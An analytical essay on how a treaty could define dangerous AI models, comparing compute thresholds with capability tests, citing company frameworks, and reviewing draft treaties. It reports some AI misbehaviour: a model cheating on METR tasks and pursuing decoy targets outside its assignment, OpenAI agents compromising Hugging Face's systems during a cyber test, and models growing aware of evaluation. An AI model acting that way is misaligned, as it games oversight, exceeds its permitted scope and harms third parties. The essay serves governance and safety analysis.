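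The third cause is compute that people spend when they use a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts, lists this among the ways to improve a model after training, in contrast to the older approach, which relied mostly on more training compute and data. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* includes an example, though it uses it to check something else. It compares two models from Alibaba's Qwen series released seven and a half months apart. The newer one took about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher, but it cost more to run because it used many more tokens in its answers. Some apparent algorithmic progress therefore comes from moving compute from training, which the rules count, to inference, which they don't.

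The post's author thinks this matters little for catastrophic risk, because using a model is cheap compared with the budgets of many criminals. He cites a study in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Barnett is more cautious and says dangerous levels of inference might require monitoring. If they took a lot of compute, he adds, they might be possible only on large clusters that a treaty would already monitor. That would help for a while, but inference is getting cheaper too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that better algorithms cut the price of reaching a fixed score by a factor of about three each year for models whose weights anyone can download, and cheaper hardware cuts it by a further factor of 1.3.

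### Property, skill and production cost

Uranium's critical mass is the same as it was in 1945, though uranium technology has changed a great deal. The difference from AI is clearer if we separate the property that makes an item dangerous, the skill of its users, and the cost of producing it.

| | Enriched uranium | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous property | Share of uranium-235, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible | What the model can do |
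| Skill in use | Experienced weapon makers may need less material | Better instructions, tools and inference draw more from the same model |
| Cost of production | About 2,400 kWh per SWU by diffusion, 50 kWh by centrifuge | Compute for a fixed ability falls several-fold a year |
| What the main legal line measures | The property | The cost of production |

Skill and cost also changed in the nuclear case, and both changes made inspectors' work harder. Critics say a skilled bomb maker needs less plutonium than the IAEA's figure of 8 kg, and centrifuges have shortened the warning other governments get when a state holds its enrichment at 20%. These changes affect how many kilograms and days an inspectorate should worry about, but not which cylinders contain highly enriched uranium.

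A compute threshold for AI models is like a treaty that defines dangerous uranium by the electricity used to enrich it, as negotiators in the 1950s might have done if they had been unable to measure isotopes. Gaseous diffusion took about 92,000 kWh to produce a kilogram of uranium at 20% enrichment and about 12,700 kWh to produce a kilogram of reactor fuel at 4%, so a limit of 50,000 kWh per kilogram would have separated the two. Modern centrifuges take about 9,600 kWh to produce a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium at 90%, which is far below that limit. Lowering the limit would not have fixed the rule, because any limit low enough to catch weapon-grade uranium from a centrifuge would also have caught reactor fuel from a diffusion plant.

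A compute threshold classifies models by how much compute developers used to train them, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. No single number sorts old and new models correctly, because a harmless model from some years ago may have taken more compute than a dangerous one does now. A fixed compute threshold therefore loses its meaning over time, unlike a definition by isotope.

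A formula fixes how many separative work units (SWU) each enrichment requires, and only the electricity used per SWU has fallen. No such formula exists for the FLOP needed to produce a given AI ability. There is presumably a minimum that no method could go below, but nobody knows how to calculate it, and the steady gains from better algorithms suggest that developers have been working well above it.

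The compute needed for a fixed AI ability can also fall much faster than the electricity needed for enrichment did. Electricity per SWU fell about 48-fold between diffusion and modern centrifuges, but this took decades, during which diffusion plants kept running. If the compute needed falls threefold each year (g = 3), it falls 48-fold in about three and a half years.

### Access and peak performance

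One objection is that the leaders' methods improve too, so a model exactly at the cap may be more capable each year and still be further behind the best. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, in which a given level of performance takes less investment over time, from a performance effect, in which a given investment yields more performance over time. Because a large investor benefits from the same improvements as a small one, it usually reaches each new ability first, and the others reach it later.

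Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute, and the compute used to train the top-scoring model in their data grew almost 5,000-fold. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

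So compute is still a good way to find the developers who are likely to reach a new ability first, but it doesn't reliably show when that ability has become available to everyone else. Hardware makes the second problem worse, because compute per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 every year, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). MIRI puts the cost of a 10²⁴ FLOP run at around a million dollars. At a g of 3, a hundredfold margin disappears in 4.2 years, and by then the same run would cost about $180,000.

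Whether access or peak performance matters more depends on the danger. In cybersecurity, a defender with a stronger model may find and fix flaws before an attacker with a weaker model can exploit them, so it matters how far the attacker is behind the leaders. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker. A better model in another company's data centre does little to hinder someone trying to make a pathogen.

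Under the two views, the threshold would move in opposite directions. The EU's AI Act compares each model with the most advanced ones, so Erben and colleagues recommended a higher threshold as those models grew. A treaty meant to prevent a particular ability would have to lower its threshold. Suppose that both thresholds started at 10²⁵ FLOP, that g was 3, and that the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, as they have according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. After two years the first threshold would have to be 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the second about 1.1 × 10²⁴, more than two hundred times lower. A treaty that copied the European number would therefore also have to state which purpose its threshold serves.

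### Would a cap slow its own drift?

A more technical objection is that efficiency gains depend on large training runs. If so, a cap would slow the progress that makes it less effective, and the table of years above would be too pessimistic.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments comparing older and newer methods at different amounts of compute. The largest gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. According to Ho's summary, the transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending this trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a total efficiency gain of more than 20,000 times. A developer limited to small runs would have gained much less from the transformer.

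The last figure is uncertain because it extends the trend five orders of magnitude past the data. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for the LSTM. They also left out post-training and did not measure the effect of better data.

A University of Chicago team reviewed past algorithmic advances for Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* and found that the largest ones had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. GPT-5 fits this pattern. Its final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI put OpenAI's total spending on research compute at about $9 billion in 2025, up from about $5 billion in 2024. The experiments that made the smaller run possible probably took more compute than ever, and the European method of counting compute excludes failed experiments. A treaty meant to slow efficiency gains by restricting compute would have to restrict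 experiments as well as final training runs.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. In that case, if compute stopped growing, AI abilities would eventually stop growing too. But the paper adds that under a lasting limit on compute, developers might concentrate on algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Past gains came from an industry whose leaders could always train something bigger, so they may not be a good guide to what people would invent under such a limit.

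The role of better data weakens the objection further. Ho thinks that much of the measured progress may come from data, such as carefully filtered text and synthetic examples aimed at particular tasks. He notes that models had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if the gains depend mainly on scale. A cap would also not affect methods that developers had found before it took effect. The objection is therefore a reason to expect a lower g under a cap than in the recent past, though nobody can yet say how much lower. Some drafts would also ban certain research.

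Uneven progress in algorithms is another problem for a schedule of yearly cuts. In the same experiments, the change from LSTM to transformer accounts for 72% of the gains at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, and small refinements fill the long periods between such changes. A cut of 67% every year would be too severe in most years and far too small in the year of a breakthrough. The parties would learn of a breakthrough only when somebody tested a model trained below the cap and found it more capable than expected.

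## Defining a model by what it can do in tests

If developers need less compute every year to train an equally dangerous model, a rule could describe the danger and require tests for it. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposed legal duties for large developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It added that the FLOP needed for a dangerous model may fall, and that a capability threshold might then make sense. Such a threshold describes what a model can do, and testers apply it by running the model.

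Anthropic and OpenAI have set capability thresholds for their own models since 2023. These thresholds are not binding as a treaty would be, because each company can change its policy on its own. They are still the most detailed wording a treaty drafter could borrow.

### How companies word their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It is Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it releases a High model and while it is developing a Critical one. Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1 and CB-2. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", at which a model without protective measures may pose a heightened risk of severe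 harm.

| Threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats |
| OpenAI, Critical, biology and chemistry | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a threat from start to finish with laboratory equipment and no human help |
| OpenAI, High, cybersecurity | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws |
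| OpenAI, Critical, cybersecurity | Without human help, produce working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for "many hardened" critical systems in real use, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon |
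| Google DeepMind, first level for mass-casualty weapons | Help people with low or medium resources enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale |

A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. The CB-1 entry follows *CB Threat Models*, a set of public notes on Anthropic's policy, and the CB-2 entry follows ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Google's entry follows its September 2025 framework.

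The companies also differ in the evidence they ask for. OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. It can then order "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. An internal group of leaders weighs the results and makes a "holistic judgment", and top management makes the final decision. Google runs "early warning" tests with an alert level meant to give notice before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic's decisions about CB-2 depend mostly on tests that need a lot of human work, according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's finding that this model had not reached CB-2.

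None of these thresholds is a number, so two inspectors who tested the same model could honestly disagree about whether its help was "meaningful" or whether three hardened systems are "many". AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* (2026) reports that Anthropic found its own capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected.

Companies also keep changing the wording. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, its ninth version in less than three years, while the IAEA has kept the same significant quantities since 1977. One change shows why a treaty would need an amendment procedure. Until May 2026, CB-2 was about helping expert teams with moderate resources. It is now about whether the model can do the work of scarce specialists. Anthropic (2026) calls the change a clarification and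 says in its version history that the new text better tracks the threat it is concerned about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new wording leaves out other ways a model could help.

The objection has some force. A government team that already employs good specialists might use a model to avoid months of failed experiments, and the old wording covers that case more easily than the new. Whether the change was right depends on which threat is more likely. But the new wording could move a model across the threshold without any change to the model itself.

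### How GPT-6 Astra became Critical

OpenAI was already classifying models as a precaution before it had to decide about GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (December 2025) reported that the company would plan and test as though each new model could be High in cybersecurity. Its models' scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system, had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity.

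On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It based this on a few days of preliminary tests and expert opinion. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" that the model might meet the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it did. OpenAI released the model two days later, but gave fewer users access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

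According to evidence published on 1 September, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. In expert-led tests, it found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also found several flaws in a well-protected operating system and used them to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

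This is strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit serious flaws. It is less clear how the evidence meets the exact wording of the definition. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems and exploits "of all severity levels", but the announcement describes one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may well have tested others, and it based its conclusion on all its evidence. An outsider with only the definition and the published results could not have reached the same conclusion with confidence.

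The consequences of crossing the threshold were also a matter of judgement. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI should halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August the company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules. It also paused some of its training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. It then decided that its safeguards were good enough for release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. Each of these decisions may have been sensible, but a treaty should not let the party that tests a model also interpret the result and revise the rule.

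### "Cannot rule out" and "cannot be excluded"

OpenAI's phrase of 7 August resembles the words "cannot be excluded" in the IAEA's definition of a significant quantity. In both cases, doubt leads to more caution. But the IAEA knows what is in the container and is unsure what a bomb maker could do with that amount. Its advisers settled on 8 kg of plutonium once, and since then inspectors have only had to weigh and measure. OpenAI was unsure about the properties of the model itself, and it has to settle that question again for every new model.

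"Cannot rule out" also depends on how much testing somebody has done. A developer that has run no tests cannot rule out any danger, so a treaty that banned every model for which a danger "cannot be ruled out" would ban all untested models. This standard might be acceptable for a duty to test or to notify an inspector, but it would be harder to defend for a ban, because a developer could never be sure of having tested enough.

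One success shows that a model can do something, but failures are much weaker evidence that it can't. A model that succeeds at an attack 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 20 attempts in a row, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. To rule out a success rate above 1% with the same confidence, testers need about 300 failures in a row. Even at a 1% success rate, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts should expect about ten successes.

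Anthropic has the same difficulty with its threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required judgements more subjective than it would like.

### Different scores for the same model

A model's score also depends on how the testers run the test and count the results. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. At 40 hours a week, those estimates range from less than two days of work to more than six weeks.

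An invented example shows how the scoring rule can matter this much. Suppose that in 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length, a model solves 40 honestly, cheats in 30 and fails in 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if the testers leave out the attempts with cheating. Tasks of this length are therefore beyond the model's time horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two. The choice of rule matters even more for longer tasks, where there may be few honest successes.

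Which rule is right depends on what the test is for. A model that finds the answers in a badly protected file has not shown that it can do the task, but finding and using such a file is a skill that matters in a cyberattack. GPT-5.6 Sol was inclined to do this in other tests too. When OpenAI gave it some of the company's hardest cyber tasks in a simulated environment, with false targets planted outside the assignment, it tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

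The software used to run a model can affect its test result as much as the scoring does. ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes puzzle tests for AI, tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory.

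The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, which is what ARC Prize uses it for. The higher score is the relevant one for a treaty meant to prevent harm, because its drafters need to know the most that somebody could get out of the model. If they wrote only "a score above 80%", both sides in a dispute could produce a genuine result that supported them.

For biological weapons, testers need to know what a person can do with the model's help. In a randomised trial, 153 novices attempted a series of biology laboratory tasks, one group with help from mid-2025 AI models and the other with only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) finished the whole series, against five of the 76 in the other group (6.6%), so one more finisher in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal.

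The researchers also pooled the results of the separate tasks and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have somewhat reduced the novices' chances of success or more than doubled them. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 630 people, four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling from 6.6%.

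OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns this kind of help to novices. According to Axios, OpenAI gave that rating in July 2025 to its ChatGPT Agent, which dates from about the same time as the models in the trial. The rating is consistent with the trial, because a company may reasonably take precautions against a danger that a small trial could neither confirm nor exclude. But governments could still dispute the rating, citing the trial against it or the upper end of the range in its defense. Models have also improved a great deal since then, so the dispute would not be about a current one.

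### Nobody knows the best score

Elicitation is the work testers do to draw out a model's best performance. OpenAI's framework asks testers to use the model's strongest settings, the best available supporting software, and a version that almost never refuses a request for safety reasons. If the company plans to release the weights, testers may also have to train the model further, because anyone with the weights could do so. OpenAI still regards the result of any one round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because other people will find better methods later.

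Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that some of its own tests had gaps of this kind. They lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which the model tries a task many times and the tester keeps the best attempt. Anthropic thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low, and it began to track such gaps.

Best-of-N is simple but can have a large effect. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To benefit, the user has to be able to tell which attempt worked. This is easy for a cyberattack, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't, but much harder for a biological protocol, where checking each answer may take weeks in a laboratory.

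A model's test score, like an enrichment reading, can be too high or too low. Cheating or leaked answers can make it too high. Too little effort or ingenuity in testing can only make it too low, and the testers have no way to find out by how much. If an inspector certifies a model in January and somebody publishes better supporting software in June, the January result no longer describes what people can do with the model.

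A treaty could deal with some of this by setting its line well below the level its parties fear. OpenAI does something similar when it starts preparing safeguards for a model that only seems likely to cross a threshold. But it is hard to choose how large the margin should be. The uncertainty covered a factor of three and a half in the trial with novices and at least 24 in METR's results, and there is no reason to expect a margin chosen for one test to suit another.

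### When a test stops being informative

A test cannot measure ability beyond its hardest questions, so Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench did not show how far its ability exceeded the test. OpenAI was also worried about contamination, the possibility that the flaws and their solutions were in the model's training data. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also used two previously unknown flaws that were not part of the test.

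Anthropic has a similar problem with its tests of AI research. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests had reached their ceiling. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence than before.

When tests are no longer enough, developers have to use less direct evidence. Anthropic's evidence about its models' ability to do AI research includes surveys of how its staff use them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) did not criticize how Anthropic presented its evidence, but recommended larger samples, different questions and more detailed answer options. It also recommended reporting other evidence that would give earlier warning. Surveys can be useful to a company that wants to know the truth, but they would be poor evidence in a treaty dispute because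 the respondents work for the party under inspection.

A treaty body would face a dilemma when replacing worn-out tests. If it published the new questions, developers could train their models on them, deliberately or by accident. If it kept them secret, a state would have to accept a verdict it could not check. Nuclear inspectors do not face this dilemma, because knowing the enrichment of the uranium standard that inspectors use to calibrate their detectors does not help anyone cheat.

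OpenAI proposes perplexity, a measure of text prediction, partly to get around this problem, since it needs no exam questions. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for it on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Eight days later OpenAI's leaders took up the idea in their proposal for shared limits. They wanted the first limit to focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour (News, 2026, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*).

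Testers give the model text it has not seen and record the probability it gave to each token that came next. The log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) gives a log-perplexity on OpenAI's main data of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki reported "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics at values below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, GPT-4 gave it 40%, and a model at 0.76 would give it 47%.

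Only about ten percentage points separate an early chatbot from a model that solves open problems in mathematics. A limit on this scale would therefore have to be precise, and the measure is not yet precise enough. Pachocki himself points out that developers use different data, that perplexity does not correspond directly to particular tasks, and that nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach. Step-by-step reasoning also makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. OpenAI took its data from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement.

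Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes perplexity as one candidate among several measures. He quotes a METR staff member who was not sure it was the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently. A better algorithm that lets a developer reach 0.76 with a tenth of the compute would fall below a compute threshold but would still be caught by a perplexity limit. A perplexity limit would, however, miss gains from post-training.

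### Testing before training ends

Developers usually get the most reliable test results after they have finished a model, when it may already be dangerous to have. Running the test can also cause harm, whereas weighing plutonium carries no comparable risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while taking a cybersecurity test.

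Supporters of capability thresholds reply that developers can test a model before it is finished, using the copies, called checkpoints, that they save during training. OpenAI's framework provides for such tests when forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release. Developers can use training compute to schedule these tests, running one each time the total grows by a set factor.

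Checkpoint tests work best if ability grows smoothly, because testers can then see a threshold coming. Anthropic's earlier policy called for a safety buffer, so that a model that passed could be scaled up sixfold before the next test. In 2024 the company admitted that its techniques could not confidently predict ability in this way, and it relied on observation and rough forecasts. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because hurried testers were bringing out less of the models' ability. Longer intervals make each test better but leave more time for a model to cross a threshold unnoticed.

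Thorough testing can also take longer than the gap between checkpoints. OpenAI needed 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to a decision about Astra. If a developer saved a checkpoint every 15 days during a 60-day training run, the results of a 25-day test would always come after the next checkpoint, unless the developer stopped the run to wait for them. A treaty could require such stops, but they would be expensive because thousands of chips would stand idle, so the developer would have a strong reason to want a quick test.

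Testers may also fail to look for the right thing. Pachocki wrote that nobody could easily have predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports him as adding that OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. He also expects models to become more aware of when someone is evaluating them, which would make a reassuring result harder to trust.

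### What tests can do that compute cannot

The best argument for capability thresholds is that they concern the danger itself. A model that can break into a well-protected operating system is dangerous whether its training took 10²⁴ or 10²⁷ FLOP. A capability threshold would also cover a small model that learned from a larger one and could stay below a compute threshold. OpenAI's framework already covers distilled models whose abilities increase unexpectedly, but it normally exempts models that OpenAI distils from one below High unless there is reason to think that they have become much more capable.

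An inspector can also test a model whose history she does not know. She cannot work out its training compute from the weights, but she can run it on computers she controls and see what it does. She may underestimate its capabilities, for the reasons above. A success would still show that the model meets the definition, and the owner could not change that result with false training records.

A capability threshold, unlike a compute threshold, does not drift as algorithms improve. OpenAI helps to prevent another kind of drift by comparing the help a model gives novices with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. A model therefore does not count as harmless just because last year's models already give the same help. The AI Act's standard, by contrast, rises with the most advanced models.

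However, a model's classification under the cybersecurity thresholds can change even if the model does not. OpenAI wants defenders to use models like Astra to find and repair flaws. If they succeed, the same model will find fewer flaws next year and might no longer be able to break into "many hardened" systems. This would be a good reason to relax the rule for that model, since it would be less dangerous. But inspectors would have to renew the classification, because it depends on both the model and its surroundings.

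Outside evaluators can repeat a developer's tests, which is the best way to avoid relying on a company's judgment of itself. METR and ARC Prize are independent of OpenAI, and the different figures they published show how much the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra vary. In August, OpenAI also promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra, but its framework provides for outside testing of capabilities only where OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and such testing is "available and feasible". Some outside work, such as METR's review of Anthropic's report, consists of reading the company's evidence, and this cannot uncover a test that the company ran badly or left out.

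Outside testers would agree more often if they had to use the same method. The large differences in the METR and ARC Prize results came from choices that a treaty body could make in advance. It could specify the supporting software, the number of attempts, the time limit, how to treat cheating, and the threshold score. Two laboratories that followed this protocol should get similar results, as laboratories do when they analyse the same uranium sample.

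But a fixed protocol gets worse at eliciting what a model can do as time passes. A protocol written in 2026 would fix that year's software and methods, and within a year an attacker would have better ones. If the treaty body let inspectors use the best methods they could find, their results would be closer to the real danger but harder for another laboratory to reproduce. The treaty body could do both, using the fixed protocol to settle disputes and unrestricted testing to decide which models need a closer look. It would then need permission to act on what the unrestricted testing found, and states have not yet shown that they would accept a finding their own experts could not repeat.

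Such testing takes weeks of expert time for each model, so a treaty that used capability thresholds would still need a quicker first filter, such as training compute, to choose which models to test.

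## How draft AI treaties combine the definitions

Governments have not agreed on any treaty that limits the training of AI models, but researchers have drafted several. Most of the drafts use training compute as the first test and add other definitions to cover dangers that a compute test would miss.

### The 2023 compute cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a complete draft treaty with two compute limits. States would ban AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone developing or using a system above a Danger Threshold of 10²¹ FLOP would have to show that they followed safeguards, such as security rules, risk assessments and outside audits. If 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars, as MIRI estimates, 10²¹ FLOP costs about a thousand dollars, so even a student's experiment could need an audit.

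Miotti credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention as models. The draft's article on preventing an AI arms race repeats the nuclear treaty's promise to negotiate in good faith almost word for word. Both older treaties also contain the draft's withdrawal clause, which lets a state leave if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The draft bans possession, transfer and use as well as development, much like the ban on chemical weapons. But it does not include an inspectorate like the OPCW. States would report their own large concentrations of chips and promise to negotiate an agency later.

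GPT-4 had already been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP when Miotti wrote, so the ban on possession, read literally, would have required states to get rid of it and every other model above that level.

A separate clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of how much compute they take. Miotti defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance "in most or all domains" but gives no test for it. In practice the compute threshold would decide most cases, and a dispute about a smaller model would depend on wording that two laboratories could easily interpret differently.

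Miotti expected better algorithms to weaken the limits. The treaty defines "algorithmic improvement" as any advance in method that reduces the compute, data, time or cost of developing advanced AI, or that makes AI more capable. But the term does not appear in the later articles, and none of them restricts such research. Instead, the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds. If algorithmic efficiency grows three- to tenfold a year, the limits would be three to ten times too loose by the next annual meeting.

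Miotti also counts only 32-bit operations, but developers mostly train with 16 bits or fewer, so a developer could argue that none of its training counted.

### A definition nobody can test

In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a much longer draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Article I forbids the parties to develop superintelligence "by any means", and Article II defines it as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

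This definition is based on performance, but testers could not safely run the test, and a positive result would come too late. Article II therefore adds a presumption. If a developer breaks the treaty's training limits without authorisation, its work "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Inspectors would only have to show that the run broke the limits without authorisation, not what the developer intended or what the model could do.

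The general purpose criterion for chemicals also puts the burden on the owner, but the owner can meet it by showing a permitted purpose. The draft has no list of permitted purposes, so a developer with a harmless reason for a large training run would have to ask for approval first. The treaty's technical body could approve exceptions, even above the main limit, for work such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

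The presumption has its most serious effect in Article XII, which lets parties take "protective actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres, against anyone whose activities are "aimed at" developing superintelligence. Except in emergencies, parties would have to try measures such as sanctions first, and any action would have to be necessary and proportionate. But a state that had evidence of an unauthorised run above the limit would not need further evidence that the run was aimed at superintelligence.

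### Three limits on training

The draft sets a Strict Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, a Strict Post-training Threshold of 10²³ and a Monitored Threshold of 10²². If a model was made before the treaty, all further training of it counts as post-training.

| Compute in the run | New model | Model made before the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Report, approval and monitoring | Report, approval and monitoring |
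| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Report, approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | Banned |

Before starting a monitored run, the developer would give the technical body its code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could ask for checkpoints during training and stop the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

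The notes explain that the separate limit on post-training is for models that already exist, although the wording of the article would also cover post-training of new ones. Scher and colleagues estimated that developers had trained 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. States cannot stop people from using these models, but they might stop people from making large changes to them. DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for post-training, or 8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times the limit.

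The counting rule is stricter than Miotti's. A developer would count the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher, so switching to 8-bit numbers would not reduce the total.

MIRI would have preferred to limit models' abilities rather than compute. But Scher and colleagues write that nobody can confidently predict, before training a new model, what it will be able to do, and MIRI adds in its note on the thresholds that a dangerous model might be impossible to contain once it exists. A developer is also less likely to cross a compute limit by accident than a limit on abilities.

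Companies forecast how well a large model will predict text by training several small ones. MIRI gives two reasons why these forecasts would not produce a safe limit. Researchers would have to connect the text-prediction score to real abilities, which is very hard, and the forecasts hold only while algorithms and data stay the same. If a halt froze both, MIRI thinks reliable predictions might become possible. The parties could then replace the initial limits with better ones.

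### Slowing the drift

The draft tries to keep the limits from losing their meaning in four ways.

The first is a restriction on research in Article VIII, which covers better training methods for general-purpose models, training spread over many small sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. Officials would sort such work into controlled research, which states must monitor, and banned research, which nobody may do, fund, teach or publish. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

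Scher and colleagues give three reasons for this. Steady progress would make ever smaller groups of chips dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of gains at the average rate. And a different approach to AI might need far less computing. Limiting compute alone would not prevent any of these.

Article VIII restricts research on methods that "would significantly increase model capabilities" or dramatically reduce the compute needed. Researchers may not know whether a method does either until someone has tried it, and a technique developed for a medical model may turn out to work for general ones. Under the draft, a research division would handle such cases by answering researchers' questions and adjusting which research is restricted as needed.

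Second, monitored runs could use only techniques on an approved list, including model architectures, training algorithms and methods for selecting data. Inspectors would read the code before approving a run, and an unlisted method would suggest that someone had done banned research. Comparing code with a list is much easier than judging a model's abilities. The definition excludes methods that leave the weights unchanged, such as better prompts, so the list would not stop people from getting better results from a finished model.

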